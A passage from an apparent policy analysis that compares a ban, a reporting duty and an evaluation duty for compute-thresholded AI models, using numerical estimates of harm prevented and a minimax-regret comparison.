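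The ban also depends most on how well compute tracks risk, which is why light duties are a better match for crude proxies. If more dangerous models fall below the threshold, each duty might prevent only half as much harm as the table assumes. At H = 1,000, the gain from reporting would then fall from 399 to about 347 and the gain from evaluation from 468 to about 149, while the ban would go from a gain of 580 to a loss of 920.

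Reporting has a different weakness, which is that nearly all its value comes from m, the one year by which it speeds up a better rule. If nobody reads the reports, so m is zero, the duty loses about 19 at the lower level of harm, despite costing only 1 a year.

An evaluation duty prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a policy in which a regulator decides whether a system can go straight to release or needs a sandbox trial, then uses the trial results to release or withdraw it. In the paper's model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, while a tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what they believe. The regulator has to make the first decision before any trial, so a simple filter such as training compute could be useful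 then.

A legislature that cannot tell whether H is nearer 100 or 1,000 might choose the duty whose worst shortfall from the best option is smallest. The ban falls short by about 265 if H is 100, and reporting falls short by 181 if H is 1,000. Evaluation falls short by at most about 113 in either case. That advantage depends on tests good enough to prevent 15 per cent of the harm, and nobody has yet shown that today's tests can do so.
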